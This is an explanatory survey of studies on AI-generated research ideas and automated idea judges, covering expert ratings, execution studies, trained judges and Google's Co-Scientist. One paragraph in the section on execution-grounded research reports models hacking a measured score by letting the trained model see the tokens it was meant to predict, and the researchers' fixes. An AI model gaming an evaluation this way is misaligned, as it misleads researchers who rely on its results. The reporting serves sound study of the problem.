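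The researchers therefore had Claude compare its proposals in a Swiss-system tournament, a format common in chess. In each round, the program pairs proposals with similar scores, and Claude picks the better one, which gets a point. No proposal drops out. After five rounds, each has between 0 and 5 points, and about six of 200 proposals will have won every time. This takes 500 comparisons, while comparing every possible pair would take 19,900.

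When the researchers ran the tournament on the conference papers, the ten highest-ranked had an average review score of 6.42 and the ten lowest-ranked 4.69. They tried one to six rounds and chose five because it gave the widest gap, so this result probably overstates how well the method works a little. The review scores were an external signal, but they only helped the researchers choose the method, and the model had no such information about its own proposals.

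### How experts rated the ideas

49 researchers each wrote one idea for $300, with a $1,000 bonus for the five best, and spent 5.5 hours on average. Their ideas were compared with two sets of 49 proposals by the model. One set contained the proposals that ranked highest in the tournament, and the first author, Chenglei Si, picked the proposals in the other by hand. All three sets had the same mix of topics.

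A model rewrote every proposal in the same style so reviewers could not recognize its source from the wording. The model's proposals were still longer, at about 1,180 words compared with 900. 79 experts reviewed the proposals without knowing who or what had written them. The table gives the average scores on a scale of 1 to 10.

| Score | Human ideas | AI ideas ranked by the model | AI ideas picked by Si |
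|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

Both sets of AI ideas were significantly more novel than the human ones, whether the researchers treated each review, each idea or each reviewer as one data point. The differences in feasibility were not significant. The human writers may not have submitted their best ideas, since 37 of the 49 came up with their idea during the study. On average, they placed it in the top 43% of their past ideas.

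The reviewers' overall scores rose with novelty (a correlation of 0.73) and excitement (0.85) but had almost no relation to feasibility (0.10), so a proposal could score well even if the reviewers doubted that anyone could carry it out. The students in Rietzschel's experiments had preferred practical ideas, but these experts were scoring proposals by the standards of a research conference.

### The model's picks and a human's picks

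Si's picks scored higher than the model's on every measure, with the largest difference in the overall score (5.34 compared with 4.85). The three main statistical tests compared each set of AI ideas only with the human ideas. A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads puts the difference between Si's picks and the model's at about two standard errors, on the border of statistical significance. The two sets shared 17 ideas, so the whole difference comes from the other 32. Since one person made all the choices, the result doesn't show that experts in general choose better than the model.

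The researchers also compared several judges with the reviewers. They took the quarter of ideas with the highest review scores and the quarter with the lowest, and checked whether a model's scores placed each idea in the correct half. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The Claude tournament method was right 53.3% of the time, and GPT-4o was right 45% or 50%, depending on how it scored the ideas.

To measure agreement among the experts, the researchers split each idea's reviewers into two groups and compared the groups' ratings. The groups agreed 56.1% of the time. On the same measure, reviewers of full papers agreed 66% of the time in an experiment at another conference, NeurIPS, and 71.9% of the time for the ICLR papers.

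The difference between 53.3% and 56.1% is too small to show that experts judge better. The models' percentages are consistent with a test of 60 ideas, in which case 53.3% would be 32 correct answers, two more than expected from guessing. But the model had the easier target. It was compared with the average of all an idea's reviewers, which is less noisy than the average of half of them used for the experts.

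Claude's accuracy was much lower here than the 71.4% it reached on conference papers. The researchers had rewritten those papers as proposals, but the research was already finished, so the papers' authors had probably dropped or changed the parts that failed. A judge that does well on such papers may do much worse on ideas that nobody has tried.

### A hundred hours of work on each idea

In the second study, 43 researchers each carried out one idea. They chose their preferred topics, and Si and colleagues then assigned them an idea at random without revealing its source, so that participants couldn't choose the most promising ideas. AI had generated 24 of the ideas, and humans had written the other 19. Participants spent an average of 103 hours on the work, then submitted their code and a short paper. Another 58 experts reviewed the results, also without knowing where the ideas came from.

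The table compares the average scores of the same ideas before and after the work.

| Score | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Change | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | −0.01 | 5.78 | 4.73 | −1.05 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | +0.08 | 5.65 | 3.90 | −1.76 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | −0.05 | 6.00 | 4.13 | −1.88 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | −0.63 | 5.38 | 3.41 | −1.98 |

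On all four measures, the AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas at first, but their scores fell significantly more and ended up lower.

The evidence that the model's ideas scored lower than the human ideas after execution is weaker than the evidence that they lost their initial lead. When the researchers treated each of the 181 reviews as a separate data point, the human ideas scored significantly higher on excitement, effectiveness, soundness and overall quality, but not on novelty. When they averaged the reviews of each project and compared the 43 projects, they found no significant differences. The second test is safer, because reviews of the same project are not independent.

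Luck in the first reviews may explain part of the fall in the AI ideas' scores. The 24 AI ideas that were carried out had an average expected effectiveness of 6.00 beforehand, while the two full sets of AI ideas averaged about 5.5. If reviewers happened to be generous to these 24, their scores would probably have fallen anyway. But even from a starting point of 5.5, the AI ideas would have lost about 1.4 points, while the human ideas lost almost nothing.

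### Whether the participants changed the ideas

Participants could also have made the AI ideas look worse by altering them or carrying them out badly. The researchers let them change details of the experiments but not the proposed method, and required them to record every change. Participants made an average of 2.9 changes to each human idea and 3.1 to each AI idea, such as switching to a newer model or a more suitable dataset. One participant received an idea so vague that the method needed new parts, and the researchers dropped that project.

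Reviewers also compared each paper with an outline of the original idea. They rated the projects based on human ideas 6.48 out of 10 for faithfulness and those based on AI ideas 6.42. A 6 means the core idea was intact but some details had changed. Both groups scored 3.58 out of 5 for code quality. Participants spent less time on the AI ideas, 94 hours compared with 113, but these ratings give no sign that they did worse work.

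To save time and money, participants replaced human evaluation with automatic evaluation in six projects, all based on AI ideas. In one case, a reviewer of the proposal had praised the plan to recruit native speakers of several languages, and a reviewer of the finished paper criticized the lack of human evaluation. But when the researchers left out these six projects, the AI ideas' scores still fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores, and by slightly larger amounts than before.

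### What a description leaves out

Reviewers of the proposals often had to assume that an idea would work. One wrote that a project would be exciting enough to publish "if the experiments show significant improvements". Reviewers of the finished papers could see the results. One AI-generated idea, "Empathetic Cascading Networks", got a low score because it did little better than a basic prompt asking for empathy.

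Reviewers of the finished work also pointed out faults that had rarely come up before, such as missing comparisons with existing methods and high computing requirements. One AI proposal relied on a nonexistent dataset, which the participant had to remove from the plan.

The AI ideas' novelty scores also fell, which is harder to explain because an experiment's results don't change how new a method is. The second group of reviewers could count five more months of published papers as existing work, but this was also true for the human ideas, which kept their novelty scores. Perhaps some methods that sounded new in a proposal looked more familiar once someone had implemented them.

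The scores that ideas received as proposals barely predicted the scores they received as finished projects. For overall quality, the correlation was 0.16 among human ideas and −0.09 among AI ideas. The strongest correlation on any measure was −0.32, for the excitement of AI ideas. With so few projects, none of these figures is clearly different from zero. The review scores are also noisy, so the true relation may be stronger. But if the true correlation were 0.16, choosing the idea with the highest proposal score out of 16 would raise the quality of the finished project by only 0.28 standard deviations on average.

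This limits human experts as much as models, because neither had seen any results when they judged the proposals. More reviewers or a better model could reduce random variation in the scores, and an expert can sometimes foresee that a method will fail, but an idea's description leaves out much of what determines its value. The survey *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) describes this as a general problem with judging ideas before running the experiments. For ideas that a computer can test, a program could run the experiments and supply the missing information.

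The tournament may explain why the AI ideas' scores fell more. It selected the proposals the model ranked highest from about 200 per topic, while each human writer submitted one idea. If experts and models both give higher ratings to proposals with certain features, such as an unusual concept or a detailed plan, this selection would raise the experts' scores without making the ideas more likely to work. Nobody has tested this explanation. A test would require also carrying out proposals that ranked low in the tournament.

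### A novelty judge that passed nearly everything

A loop that revises an idea until a judge approves it has no effect if the judge approves the first draft. *Read, Grep, and Synthesize* (Choi and Song, 2026) asked GPT-5 to propose a new method for each of 30 machine learning problems. The prompt included summaries of up to 21 published methods as inspiration. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then searched for similar papers and scored the proposal's novelty from 1 to 5. If the score was below 4, the program sent GPT-5 the judge's reasons and the similar papers, and GPT-5 tried again, for up to ten rounds.

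In one condition, the program looked for relevant summaries in seven fields, and 28 of the 30 first drafts passed. In the other, it picked the summaries at random, and 26 passed. The average number of rounds was 1.07 in the first condition and 1.13 in the second.

Most first drafts scored exactly 4. A proposal could earn this score by combining known methods in a way the judge's search had not found in earlier work. Such combinations are easy to produce, and few are worth trying. The six proposals that went through revision ended with scores close to 5, so a stricter threshold would have made the loop run more often. No human rated any of the proposals, so it is unclear whether this would have produced better ideas.

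The generator and judge came from different companies, so this was not strictly a model judging its own ideas, and the judge's leniency can't come from a preference for its own writing. The result is similar to that of the 2024 study, in which Claude rejected about 1% of its own proposals when checking them for novelty and feasibility.

The random summaries worked about as well as the relevant ones. When the judge compared first drafts in pairs, it rated the draft written with random summaries more novel 16 times and the one written with relevant summaries more novel 14 times. This gives some support to Gwern's plan to pair concepts at random, though the ratings came only from a model.

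### What newer studies find

Newer models have long since replaced those in the two Stanford studies, and experts strongly prefer the newer models' proposals. In *Ideation Arena*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected more than 6,000 blind comparisons from 105 computer scientists. Each system read the titles and abstracts of the papers cited by a real study, then proposed its own method. GPT-5.1 came first of 24 systems, and GPT-4o, which dates from the same year as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, came 21st. Their Elo ratings differed by 464 points, which implies that experts would prefer GPT-5.1's proposal to GPT-4o's about 94% of the time.

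However, nobody carried out these ideas. Overall, the experts preferred more specific proposals, and the best systems wrote formulas, algorithms and detailed experimental plans, while the weakest gave only an outline. Some of the improvement may therefore be in how the ideas were described rather than in the ideas themselves.

Model judges have also improved. Gemini 3 Pro, the best of 14 judges, agreed with the experts' overall preferences 72.6% of the time, compared with 59.5% for GPT-4o. Pairs of experts agreed 56.8% of the time, though this figure may not be directly comparable with the models' scores. The models did worst on feasibility, where Gemini reached 64.6% and most judges scored below 60%.

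*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared AI research proposals with research that people later published. Six models, none of them among the strongest of 2026, wrote more than 90,000 proposals using papers from before that year. Eleven experts then reviewed 192 documents, half of them AI proposals and half papers from 2026, without knowing their source. On a 100-point scale, the proposals scored 4 points lower than the papers on presentation but 20 points lower on expected success. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's proposals scored higher than the papers on soundness, presentation and contribution, but reviewers still thought them less likely to succeed.

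These reviewers were more skeptical than those of 2024, who had expected the AI ideas to work slightly better than the human ones. Part of the reason may be that researchers had already made the ideas in the published papers work. The reviewers also labeled 86% of the AI proposals and 39% of the papers as AI-generated, so they may have marked down the proposals they recognized.

Models still repeat ideas, although assigning topics reduces the repetition. Zhong and colleagues scored how little the ideas in a set had in common. Human papers on machine learning systems scored 85 out of 100. When the models knew only the general field, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored 17 and K2 Horizon 49. Giving each proposal its own topic raised K2 Horizon's score to 83. But when the researchers had two of the models generate up to 17 times as many proposals, the share of human ideas that the proposals matched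 rose slowly and then leveled off far below the human level.

Models also favor certain kinds of ideas. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) found that their proposals concentrate on connecting separate areas and combining existing methods, while human researchers find and address gaps in more varied ways. Gwern's daydreaming prompt has the model look for connections between concepts, so it would strengthen this tendency.

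In economics, *The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026) found that AI-generated research was 2.23 standard deviations below human work in idea quality and 0.90 below in execution, so better execution alone would leave most of the gap.

A judge that rewards novelty may even select the wrong ideas. *HindSight* (2026) checked whether 200 AI ideas matched papers that researchers later published. Ideas that a model judge rated as more novel were less likely to have a match (a correlation of −0.29). This test disadvantages original ideas, because an idea can match a later paper only if someone else also thought of it. But in Zhong and colleagues' expert review, AI proposals without a human counterpart scored lower for expected success than those with one (47 compared with 54). By that measure, most of the unmatched ideas were weaker, rather than good ideas that researchers had not thought of yet.

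## Automated judges compared with thousands of scientists

The two Stanford studies covered fewer than 150 ideas, all about language models. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested automated judges on a much larger scale in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*. Thousands of scientists rated hypotheses that language models had generated from the scientists' own papers, and the automated judges' scores agreed only weakly with those ratings. A model that the researchers then trained on the ratings did better.

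### Asking authors about their own papers

The researchers collected 121,640 papers in biology, medicine, chemistry and the social sciences that appeared online after 2023. OpenAI's o3-mini extracted the puzzle each paper addressed, the background facts and the paper's hypotheses. Then 26 models received the puzzle and the background and proposed their own hypotheses. One puzzle, for example, was why borrowers repay small loans more reliably when a whole group is liable for them. The paper's hypothesis was that group members watch and pressure one another.

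The ratings would mean little if the models had already seen the authors' answers, so the researchers left out arXiv, a preprint site whose papers are common in training data. They also discarded any puzzle or background with a sentence too similar to the authors' hypotheses, using a threshold that caught 95% of test paraphrases.

Each author received five hypotheses, chosen to differ in meaning as much as possible. After passing a short test on the criteria, the authors rated each hypothesis from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility (whether someone could test it) and probability of being true. They also said how likely they were to study it. The researchers dropped ratings from authors who barely remembered their paper or seemed to have answered carelessly.

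Of 112,101 scientists invited, 6,749 (6%) took part, and 5,259 of them supplied the 25,139 usable sets of ratings. The participants resembled the other scientists in age, publications, citations and past use of AI, but the low response rate could still have produced an unusual sample, because people with strong opinions about AI may have been more likely to answer.

These raters had an advantage over both the generators and the judges, because they had already researched the puzzle. But they knew that AI had written the hypotheses, and they didn't rate any written by humans. The study therefore can't show whether a colleague would have written better ones. The ratings are also informed opinions, since nobody tested the hypotheses.

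### Scores in the upper middle

Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and a version of OpenAI's o4-mini that searches the web scored the same hypotheses on the same criteria. In some runs, the prompt included the author's own hypotheses so the judge could imitate the author's perspective. No judge's scores correlated with the scientists' ratings above 0.35 on any criterion. By the rule for best-of-n, a judge with a correlation of 0.35 that picks from 16 ideas would improve the quality of its pick by 0.62 standard deviations. The real gain could be smaller, because the correlation was measured across hypotheses about thousands of papers, and ideas about a single paper may be harder to tell apart.

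The scientists used the whole scale, but the judges gave most hypotheses a score in the upper middle. Telling the judges to give a 1 or a 9 where an idea deserved it raised the standard deviation of their scores by only 0.33 points. If a judge gives nearly every idea a 6 or a 7, best-of-n has to choose among tied ideas.

The researchers also tested judges on 5,000 pairs of hypotheses. In each pair, the same scientist had rated one hypothesis higher than the other. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each judge agreed with the scientist. The reward models in the first row were trained on general human preferences.

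| Judge | Method | Novelty | Feasibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three leading reward models | Separate scores | 47–51 | 50–53 | 51–55 |
| o4-mini with web search | Separate scores | 43 | 41 | 55 |
| DeepSeek R1 | Separate scores | 41 | 40 | 48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Separate scores | 30 | 36 | 43 |
| o4-mini with web search | Direct comparison | 61 | 59 | 61 |
| DeepSeek R1 | Direct comparison | 55 | 56 | 60 |
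| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Direct comparison | 53 | 58 | 60 |

Bao and colleagues conclude that existing methods judge novelty at close to chance. The results below 50% understate the judges' ability, because a judge that gave both hypotheses the same score got no credit, though guessing would have been right half the time. When the models had to choose the better hypothesis, they beat chance slightly. But their answers changed when the researchers swapped the order of the hypotheses or asked which was worse, so part of this gain may come from the wording.

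Formulas for measuring novelty did no better. Perplexity scores, which measure how surprising each hypothesis is to a model, correlated strongly across four small models (0.84 to 0.94) but had almost no relation to the scientists' novelty ratings.

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, also found that separate scores can hide differences. They had a model score 513 accepted and 513 rejected conference papers matched for soundness and presentation. The accepted papers averaged 2.84 and the rejected ones 2.85. The model did better with practical problems, where it scored unconventional solutions at 3.02 out of 5 and conventional ones at 2.60. But when it judged the same item three times, its verdicts were consistent only 40% of the time.

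### Judging writing without errors to find

A judge can often pick the text people prefer just by noticing mistakes. Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this in *Beyond Correctness*. Their benchmark, WritingPreferenceBench, has 1,800 pairs of texts in English and Chinese, including stories, poems and advertisements. To build it, they removed texts with serious errors and pairs that differed greatly in length. In each remaining pair, at least two of three trained annotators had scored the same text higher for creative quality.

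The researchers prompted 14 models to choose the better text, and on average the models agreed with the annotators 53.9% of the time. In English, Doubao 1.5 Pro reached 68.7% and OpenAI's o3 reached 48.1%. Models that reasoned before answering had no consistent advantage.

Four standard reward models averaged 52.7%. This figure is uncertain because two of them have identical published English scores in seven of eight genres, which may be a copying error. Of three other reward models trained to write out their reasoning before judging, the best scored 81.8% in English and 73.3% in Chinese. The paper's abstract gives 81.8% as the result for this type of model, but the three averaged only about 65% across both languages. The best model's score suggests that a judge can learn some literary preferences, although it's unclear why the other two learned so much less.

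### A judge trained on the scientists' ratings

Bao and colleagues trained Qwen3 14B to predict which of two hypotheses a scientist would rate higher. The model reads a hypothesis, the puzzle and the scientist's own hypotheses, and gives separate scores for novelty, feasibility and probability. For each criterion, training reduces

loss = −log σ(score of preferred hypothesis − score of other hypothesis − λ × difference between the scientist's ratings),

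where σ is the same function as in the DPO formula. Unlike DPO, this method can take account of how much better the preferred hypothesis is. If λ is above 0, a pair that the scientist rated 8 and 3 pushes the model's scores further apart than a pair rated 6 and 5.

In biology, the trained judge agreed with the scientists on 69% of pairs for novelty, 62% for feasibility and 67% for probability. A separate version for the social sciences reached 64%, 62% and 67%. The researchers emphasize the large improvement over existing reward models. The improvement over o4-mini's direct comparisons is smaller, at 3 to 8 percentage points in biology. But the trained judge scores each hypothesis separately, so their order doesn't affect its scores.

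Under the bell-curve assumptions used for best-of-n, an accuracy of 69% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56. Using such a judge to choose from 16 ideas would raise the chosen idea's novelty rating by about one standard deviation. This estimate is probably too high, because the test left out pairs that the scientist had rated equally, which are the hardest to order.

For comparison, the researchers calculated how often human peer reviewers agree. In reviews of 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences, when one reviewer's score favored one of two papers, another's favored the same paper 61% of the time. The trained judge's accuracy is slightly higher, but that doesn't mean it judges better than a scientist. The reviewers were assessing finished papers, many of them in computer science, and the scores for two papers usually came from different people. The trained judge also saw the hypotheses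 of the scientist whose ratings it had to predict. A fairer test would have a second expert rate the same hypotheses with the same information.

### The scientists' own caution

Among hypotheses rated by the same scientist, one extra point for probability went with a 0.31-point rise in willingness to study the idea, compared with 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty. Scientists in biology and medicine gave probability somewhat more weight than social scientists did.

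In the 2024 Stanford study, by contrast, reviewers' overall scores correlated closely with novelty. A reviewer loses little if an exciting proposal fails, whereas these scientists were considering work they would have to do themselves.

The scientists also preferred hypotheses that resembled their own, even among those they had rated equally for novelty, feasibility and probability. A rise of 0.1 in similarity, on a scale where 1 means identical, had about the same effect on their preference as an extra point for novelty. Similar hypotheses also got higher ratings for probability. The scientists had investigated their own hypotheses and may have had evidence that similar ones were true, so this preference isn't necessarily vanity.

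If a developer trained a judge on the scientists' willingness to study ideas, the judge would probably learn to favor likely and familiar ones, and best-of-n would then select cautious ideas. Bao and colleagues' judge partly avoids this problem because it scores novelty separately, so a developer can give novelty more weight. But its novelty score predicts what would seem new to one scientist, which may differ from what is new to the field.

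### Learning from citations

In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) used citations as an external signal instead of asking scientists for ratings. They built 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and about the same time, in which one paper had clearly more citations. Their judge reads both titles and abstracts, reasons about them, and predicts which paper has more citations. It is trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one.

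The researchers counted a test answer as correct only if the judge chose the right paper in both orders, so independent random guesses would score 25%. A judge based on Qwen3 30B improved from 69.7% to 82.7%, slightly above GPT-5.4's 81.6%. A 4B version improved from 58.1% to 77.3% and scored 80.9% on 2025 papers, which were newer than any in its training data. Both judges also became better at predicting which of two conference papers had higher review scores.

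The test papers described finished research, so the new judge may be worse at assessing untried ideas. In the 2024 study, Claude chose well between finished papers but hardly better than chance between untried ideas. Relying on citations may also encourage caution, since a paper ahead of its time can go uncited for years, as Tong and colleagues acknowledge.

In the next step, the researchers used the 4B judge to train an idea generator. The generator reads a highly cited paper and writes several ideas for follow-up research. The judge compares every idea with every other, and

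reward = number of comparisons won ÷ (number of ideas − 1).

With eight ideas, for example, this takes 28 comparisons, and an idea that beats five of the other seven earns 0.71.

One of the generator's test papers was about whether reinforcement learning can take a model beyond what it could already do. The generator proposed rewarding lines of reasoning that had high potential but low probability under the original model. Its reasoning left open how to measure potential, suggesting "maybe a confidence threshold".

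Three large models then compared ideas from before and after training, deciding by majority vote. They preferred the trained 30B generator's ideas for 81.5% of papers. When the researchers repeated the training with a 4B judge that had never learned from citations, the figure was 73.0%, so most of the gain didn't depend on the citation data. Citations made more of a difference for papers published after those used in training, where the figures were 83.0% with the citation-trained judge and 70.5% with the other judge.

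No human rated these ideas or carried them out. The generator may have learned to write ideas that language models in general rate highly, which would raise its scores from both the judge used to train it and the models used to test it. Tong and colleagues list the lack of experiments as a limitation and suggest implementing some of the ideas.

### Similar ideas from different models

A better judge can still choose only from the ideas that models generate. Bao and colleagues found that the 19 models that did not reason before answering generated similar hypotheses for the same paper, while models that reasoned generated more varied ones. Models from the same company were no more alike than models from different companies.

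All the models proposed null hypotheses less often than the human authors did. A null hypothesis claims that something has no effect or that two things are unrelated. The researchers suggest that models rarely propose them because journals rarely publish null results, so training data contains few examples. The prompt also asked for "publishable" hypotheses, which may have contributed. Models can write null hypotheses when asked, since o3-mini wrote 1,000 to train the program that counted them.

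*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang et al.) found an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82 between two models' answers to the same request. When asked to describe a line of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used some of the same phrases.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these figures exaggerate the problem. Jiang and colleagues compared them with the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which is naturally low. Schaeffer and colleagues instead measured pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request. These pairs had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8, the level Jiang and colleagues treated as a sign of sameness. In the original study, answers to the same request exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains.

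Schaeffer and colleagues also reexamined the metaphors for time. In data from 43 of the original study's models, 90% of the answers compared time to a river and only 3% used weaving, the supposed second cluster. The rest used many rarer images. People may also favor the river, since the metaphor is ancient, but neither study measured this. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot but suspected that language models wrote most of them.

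Rewording the request made answers more varied. In one version, the model had to consider which metaphor most models would produce and then take a different approach. Across 12 topics, this reduced the most common idea's share from 48% to about 35% of the answers that a labeling model could classify. The effective number of different ideas, which gives rare ideas less weight, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance.

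## Idea loops checked by experiment or proof

A judge that reads only a description of an idea has to guess whether it would work. For some ideas, a computer can run the experiment and return the result to the model. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) built such a loop for research on language models. Chenglei Si had also led the two Stanford studies in which AI ideas lost their early advantage once researchers carried them out.

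### An automatic laboratory

The models worked on two problems. In pretraining, they had to train a small language model of 124 million weights more efficiently. Each idea got a 25-minute training run and a score based on how well the resulting model predicted new text. In post-training, they had to improve GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, so that a model of 1.5 billion weights solved more mathematics problems. They could propose anything from a different learning rate to a new architecture.

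Each idea is a few sentences of plain English. A coding model writes ten versions of the changes to the original program and gets up to two chances to revise any version that doesn't fit the program. The system takes the first version that fits, runs the experiment and returns the score. When Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 coded their own pretraining ideas, at least 90% of each model's ideas produced a valid result. For Sonnet's post-training ideas, the share was 84% when Sonnet wrote the code and 42% when GPT-5 did, so a run can fail because of the coding rather than the idea.

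Models can also hack a measured score. During development, they several times changed the small model's attention mechanism in a way that let it see the tokens it was supposed to predict. The researchers responded with a final test in which the small model predicts one token at a time. For post-training, they moved the scoring code to a file the system could not change.

Some sensible-sounding ideas failed badly. Sonnet proposed rewarding a model for giving varied answers to the same problem, which resembles a method other researchers had recently published. When the system ran the idea, accuracy was 19.2%, compared with 48.0% for the original program. The problem may be this implementation rather than the method, but the description gives no reason to expect such a result.

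### Searching with measured results

Si and colleagues first used the scores to guide an evolutionary search, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. The model writes a batch of 50 or 80 ideas, and the system runs them all. In the next round, half of the new ideas combine or vary earlier ones that beat the original program. For the other half, the model sees a random sample of earlier ideas and must propose something different. The share of ideas built on earlier successes grows over about ten rounds.

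| | Post-training: problems solved | Pretraining: time to reach a target |
|---|---|---|
| Original program | 48.0% | 35.9 minutes |
| Best idea from the search | 69.4% | 19.7 minutes |
| Best human result | 68.8% | 2.1 minutes |

The human post-training result comes from a Stanford graduate class whose students had the same training time. The 0.6-point lead over the best student means little, because 69.4% is the highest of about 500 scores on one set of problems and probably includes some luck. The pretraining record comes from a public contest in which people had built on one another's improvements since June 2024.

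Experiment results helped the model find better ideas. With GPT-5 on the pretraining problem, the search clearly beat best-of-n with the same number of ideas as soon as the model could see earlier scores. But progress often stopped early. Sonnet found its best post-training method near the start, by dropping part of the standard GRPO formula and tuning the settings. GPT-5 also leveled off early, and only Opus kept improving. The researchers didn't test whether any of the winning ideas also help larger models.

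### Training on measured results

The researchers then used the scores as a reward to train Qwen3 30B to propose better ideas. Each round had 256 ideas for post-training or 128 for pretraining, and an idea that failed to run earned 0. The average post-training reward, which is the accuracy, rose from 0.253 to 0.343 in 40 rounds. The average pretraining reward rose from 0.194 to 0.246 in 68 rounds. The score of the best idea in each round did not rise over the course of training on either problem.

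The model had settled on ideas that were easy to carry out. At the start of pretraining, 51 of the 128 ideas involved one of two simple changes, swapping one standard normalization step for another or averaging the weights from different points in training. By the end, 119 of the 128 did. The model's reasoning also became much shorter, probably because ideas that followed long reasoning had more often failed to run. Since failures count as 0, the average may have risen partly because more of the ideas ran.

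A made-up example shows why training has this effect. Suppose a simple change runs successfully 90% of the time and then gives an accuracy of 50%, while an ambitious one runs 40% of the time and gives 65%. If failed runs score zero, the average rewards are 0.45 and 0.26, so training makes the simple change more common. A researcher who needs only one excellent method would rather have several attempts at the ambitious change. The formula that He and colleagues derived for training on the majority vote implies the same result, because training raises the odds of ideas with higher rewards, whatever the source of the reward. An external signal can correct a model's mistaken belief about an idea, but it does not by itself preserve variety.

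Si and colleagues tried three remedies in short post-training runs. They showed the model earlier ideas with their results, rewarded longer reasoning, and penalized ideas that resembled those from the previous round. None clearly helped. The penalty kept the ideas varied, but their scores rose no faster than before.

### Debates between hypotheses

In most sciences, researchers can't run hundreds of experiments to guide a search. Google's Co-Scientist, described in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025), relies on a model's judgment to narrow down the hypotheses before laboratory testing. The version tested in the paper uses Gemini 2.0 in every role.

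A scientist first states a research goal. Gemini searches the literature, writes hypotheses, and reviews each one for correctness and novelty. The hypotheses then enter a tournament with an Elo rating of 1,200 each. In the standard Elo system,

chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) ÷ 400)),

and a winner gains more points when its victory was unlikely. For a match between highly rated hypotheses, Gemini simulates a debate among scientists over several turns and then names the winner. Other matches take a single comparison. Gemini also rewrites and combines the leading hypotheses, and the new versions have to compete against the originals. Finally, it summarizes the criticisms that keep coming up and adds them to its later prompts.

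Across 203 research goals, the highest ratings rose throughout the process. This shows that Gemini judged the later hypotheses to be better, but not that they were. To check the ratings against known answers, the researchers gave Co-Scientist the questions in GPQA, a difficult multiple-choice science test. Answers with higher ratings were right more often, even among answers to the same question, and the highest-rated answer was right for 78.4% of the questions.

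The individual reviews were less reliable. The researchers measured how often a review scored a right answer above a wrong one, where guessing would give 50%. The rate was 63% to 65% on GPQA and 52% on a set of research questions from recent biology papers. Adding the summary of common criticisms raised the biology rate to 60%, and the correlation between review scores and hypothesis quality rose from 0.10 to 0.23. As in the mathematics experiments, a model seems to judge answers to closed questions better than open-ended ideas.

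When Gemini rated the novelty of hypotheses from published papers, web search lowered its average score from 6.1 to 2.4 out of 10. This was an easy test, because the search could find the papers the hypotheses came from. Search doesn't help with ideas that are unpublished because they aren't worth publishing, like many of the combinations that passed Choi and Song's novelty judge.

For 11 of the research goals, the experts who had set them ranked the outputs of Co-Scientist and three other models from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but the experts' preference was slight, since random ranking would give an average of about 2.5.

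### What the laboratory tests added

The researchers tested some of the hypotheses on cells. They asked Co-Scientist which existing drugs might treat acute myeloid leukemia, a blood cancer, and gave its 30 highest-rated suggestions to oncologists, who chose five. Three of the five inhibited leukemia cells. There was already some evidence for these drugs, and one of them, binimetinib, had shown little benefit in an earlier trial with patients.

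Next, Co-Scientist looked for drugs with no earlier evidence against this leukemia. Experts chose three, and one of them, KIRA6, inhibited the cells. Only an experiment could have shown how much its effect varied between cell types. KIRA6 produced half its maximum effect at 10 nanomolar in the most sensitive type of leukemia cell and at 180 nanomolar in the non-leukemia control cells. But two other types of leukemia cell needed 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, so the drug would harm the control cells before reaching those doses.

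Experts also chose three of its suggested targets for treating liver fibrosis, and drugs aimed at two of them reduced scarring in lab-grown liver tissue. In total, six of the 11 drugs and targets that experts chose had the intended effect.

That rate is promising, but we can't tell from it how much the tournament contributed, because experts made the final choice each time and nobody tested low-rated hypotheses for comparison. The best evidence for the ratings comes from a single striking case, in which scientists asked Co-Scientist how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. Its top-ranked hypothesis matched a discovery that those scientists had made but not yet published.

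The laboratory results also didn't feed back into the ratings. The experiments tested the output of a loop in which the model had judged its own hypotheses, with help from the literature and experts. Gottweis and colleagues list learning from experiments as future work.

### Predicting experiments instead of running them

Even when a computer can run every experiment, doing so can be too expensive. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* that a typical reinforcement learning run would need results for 25,600 ideas. Testing each idea would take 45 hours on a graphics processor (GPU), so testing them all would take about 1.15 million GPU-hours and cost more than $16 million. The researchers instead had a second model predict most of the results.

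Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, measured how well a language model can predict which research ideas will work, using records of 2,653 real experiments in language model research. Claude Opus 5 read a description of an original program and a proposed change, then predicted how much the change would help. Across five kinds of experiment, the rank correlation between predicted and actual results averaged 0.51 when the model relied on its general knowledge, and 0.77 when the prompt included results from earlier experiments of the same kind. By the rule for best-of-n, these correlations correspond to gains of roughly 0.9 and 1.4 standard deviations when choosing from 16 ideas.

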